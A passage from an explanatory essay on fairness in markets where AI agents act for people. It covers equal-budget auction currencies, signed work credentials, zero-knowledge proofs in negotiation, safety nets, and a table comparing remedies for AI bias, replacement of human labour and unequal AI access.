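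Equal access to a model may not be enough, because people would still differ in how much compute, data and money their agents could use. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which agents would use to bid in auctions for shared resources, such as computing power or a place at the front of a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of a fair result is that nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

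Suppose two people each get 100 units to bid with. One needs a tax return done tonight, so their agent bids 70 for a fast slot. The other can wait until morning, so their agent spends 10 and keeps 90 for later. They end up with different things, but the auction passes the test if neither would swap. If the agents used ordinary money, the richer user could take the fast slot every time.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal results, because a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resources. They also acknowledge that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. The scheme needs proof of personhood, since otherwise one user could collect the currency many times under false names.

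Some of their other proposals would help with bias. One is a digital credential that lists a seller's completed jobs, signed by a marketplace so that nobody can alter it. The credential raises γ, the weight on individual evidence in the earlier formula for predicting quality, so beliefs about people in general count for less. If γ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the buyer in that example values the translator's work at $98.75 instead of $95. New sellers would gain nothing until they had finished some jobs.

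Another proposal would use zero-knowledge proofs to protect people in negotiations. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A buyer's agent could use one to prove that it can afford a 60-dollar translation without revealing that its budget is 90 dollars. That would remove one reason for an agent to disclose its budget, a mistake that cost some users money in the experiments by Zhu, Sun and colleagues.

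An assistant can't protect someone who adds too little to what AI does alone. For these people, Tomašev and colleagues recommend a stronger safety net, including unemployment insurance, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and negative income taxes, which pay people whose earnings fall below a set level. They also recommend training people to work with AI, but cite evidence that retraining programs for displaced workers have had limited success.

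### How the remedies compare

Even if all bias were removed, a translator working without AI would still have to compete with an AI price of 6 dollars. The table shows how well each remedy works against each of the three problems.

| Remedy | AI buyers favor AI | AI replaces labor | People have unequal AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the AI buyer | Reduces the bias, sometimes at the expense of good judgment | No effect on the AI price | Helps people whose offers lack AI style |
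| One format for all offers | Removes bias based on style but not on identity | No effect | Evens out writing but not bargaining |
| Audits | Reveal the bias so that firms can correct it | No effect | Can reveal who loses from weak or no AI help |
| Transfers and shared ownership | Replace income but not deals | Replace income but not work | Narrow the gap in income |
| Taxes on firms' use of AI | Offset the bias by making AI offers dearer | Slow replacement, but discourage investment | May make good assistants more expensive |
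| Subsidies for human work | Offset the bias | Win back work at a high cost | Little effect |
| Steering technology | Can make human work valuable enough to overcome the bias | Helps while people still add to AI's work | Helps only people who can get the new tools |
| The same assistant for everyone | Removes bias based on style but not on identity | Helps people who add enough to AI's work | Removes much of the gap |
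| Signed records of past work | Give the buyer better evidence | No effect | Help established sellers more than new ones |

Transfers and shared ownership help make up for income lost to either bias or replacement, and governments can pay without knowing why someone lost work. That is an advantage when employment records can't separate the two causes. But if bias is the cause, the public pays for a mistake that firms could have fixed.

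Subsidies, steering and universal assistance can also help people win deals under both mechanisms. Subsidies work even for people who add nothing to what AI does, but they cost the most per job. Steering and assistance cost less but work only while people still add something buyers will pay for.

Correcting biased software is worthwhile even if replacement is the larger problem, because it makes other remedies cheaper. At an AI price of 6 dollars, the government has to pay about 39 dollars to keep the translator in work if the publisher's software is biased, and about 34 dollars if it isn't. The publisher also gains, because its software no longer rejects translators who offer better value.
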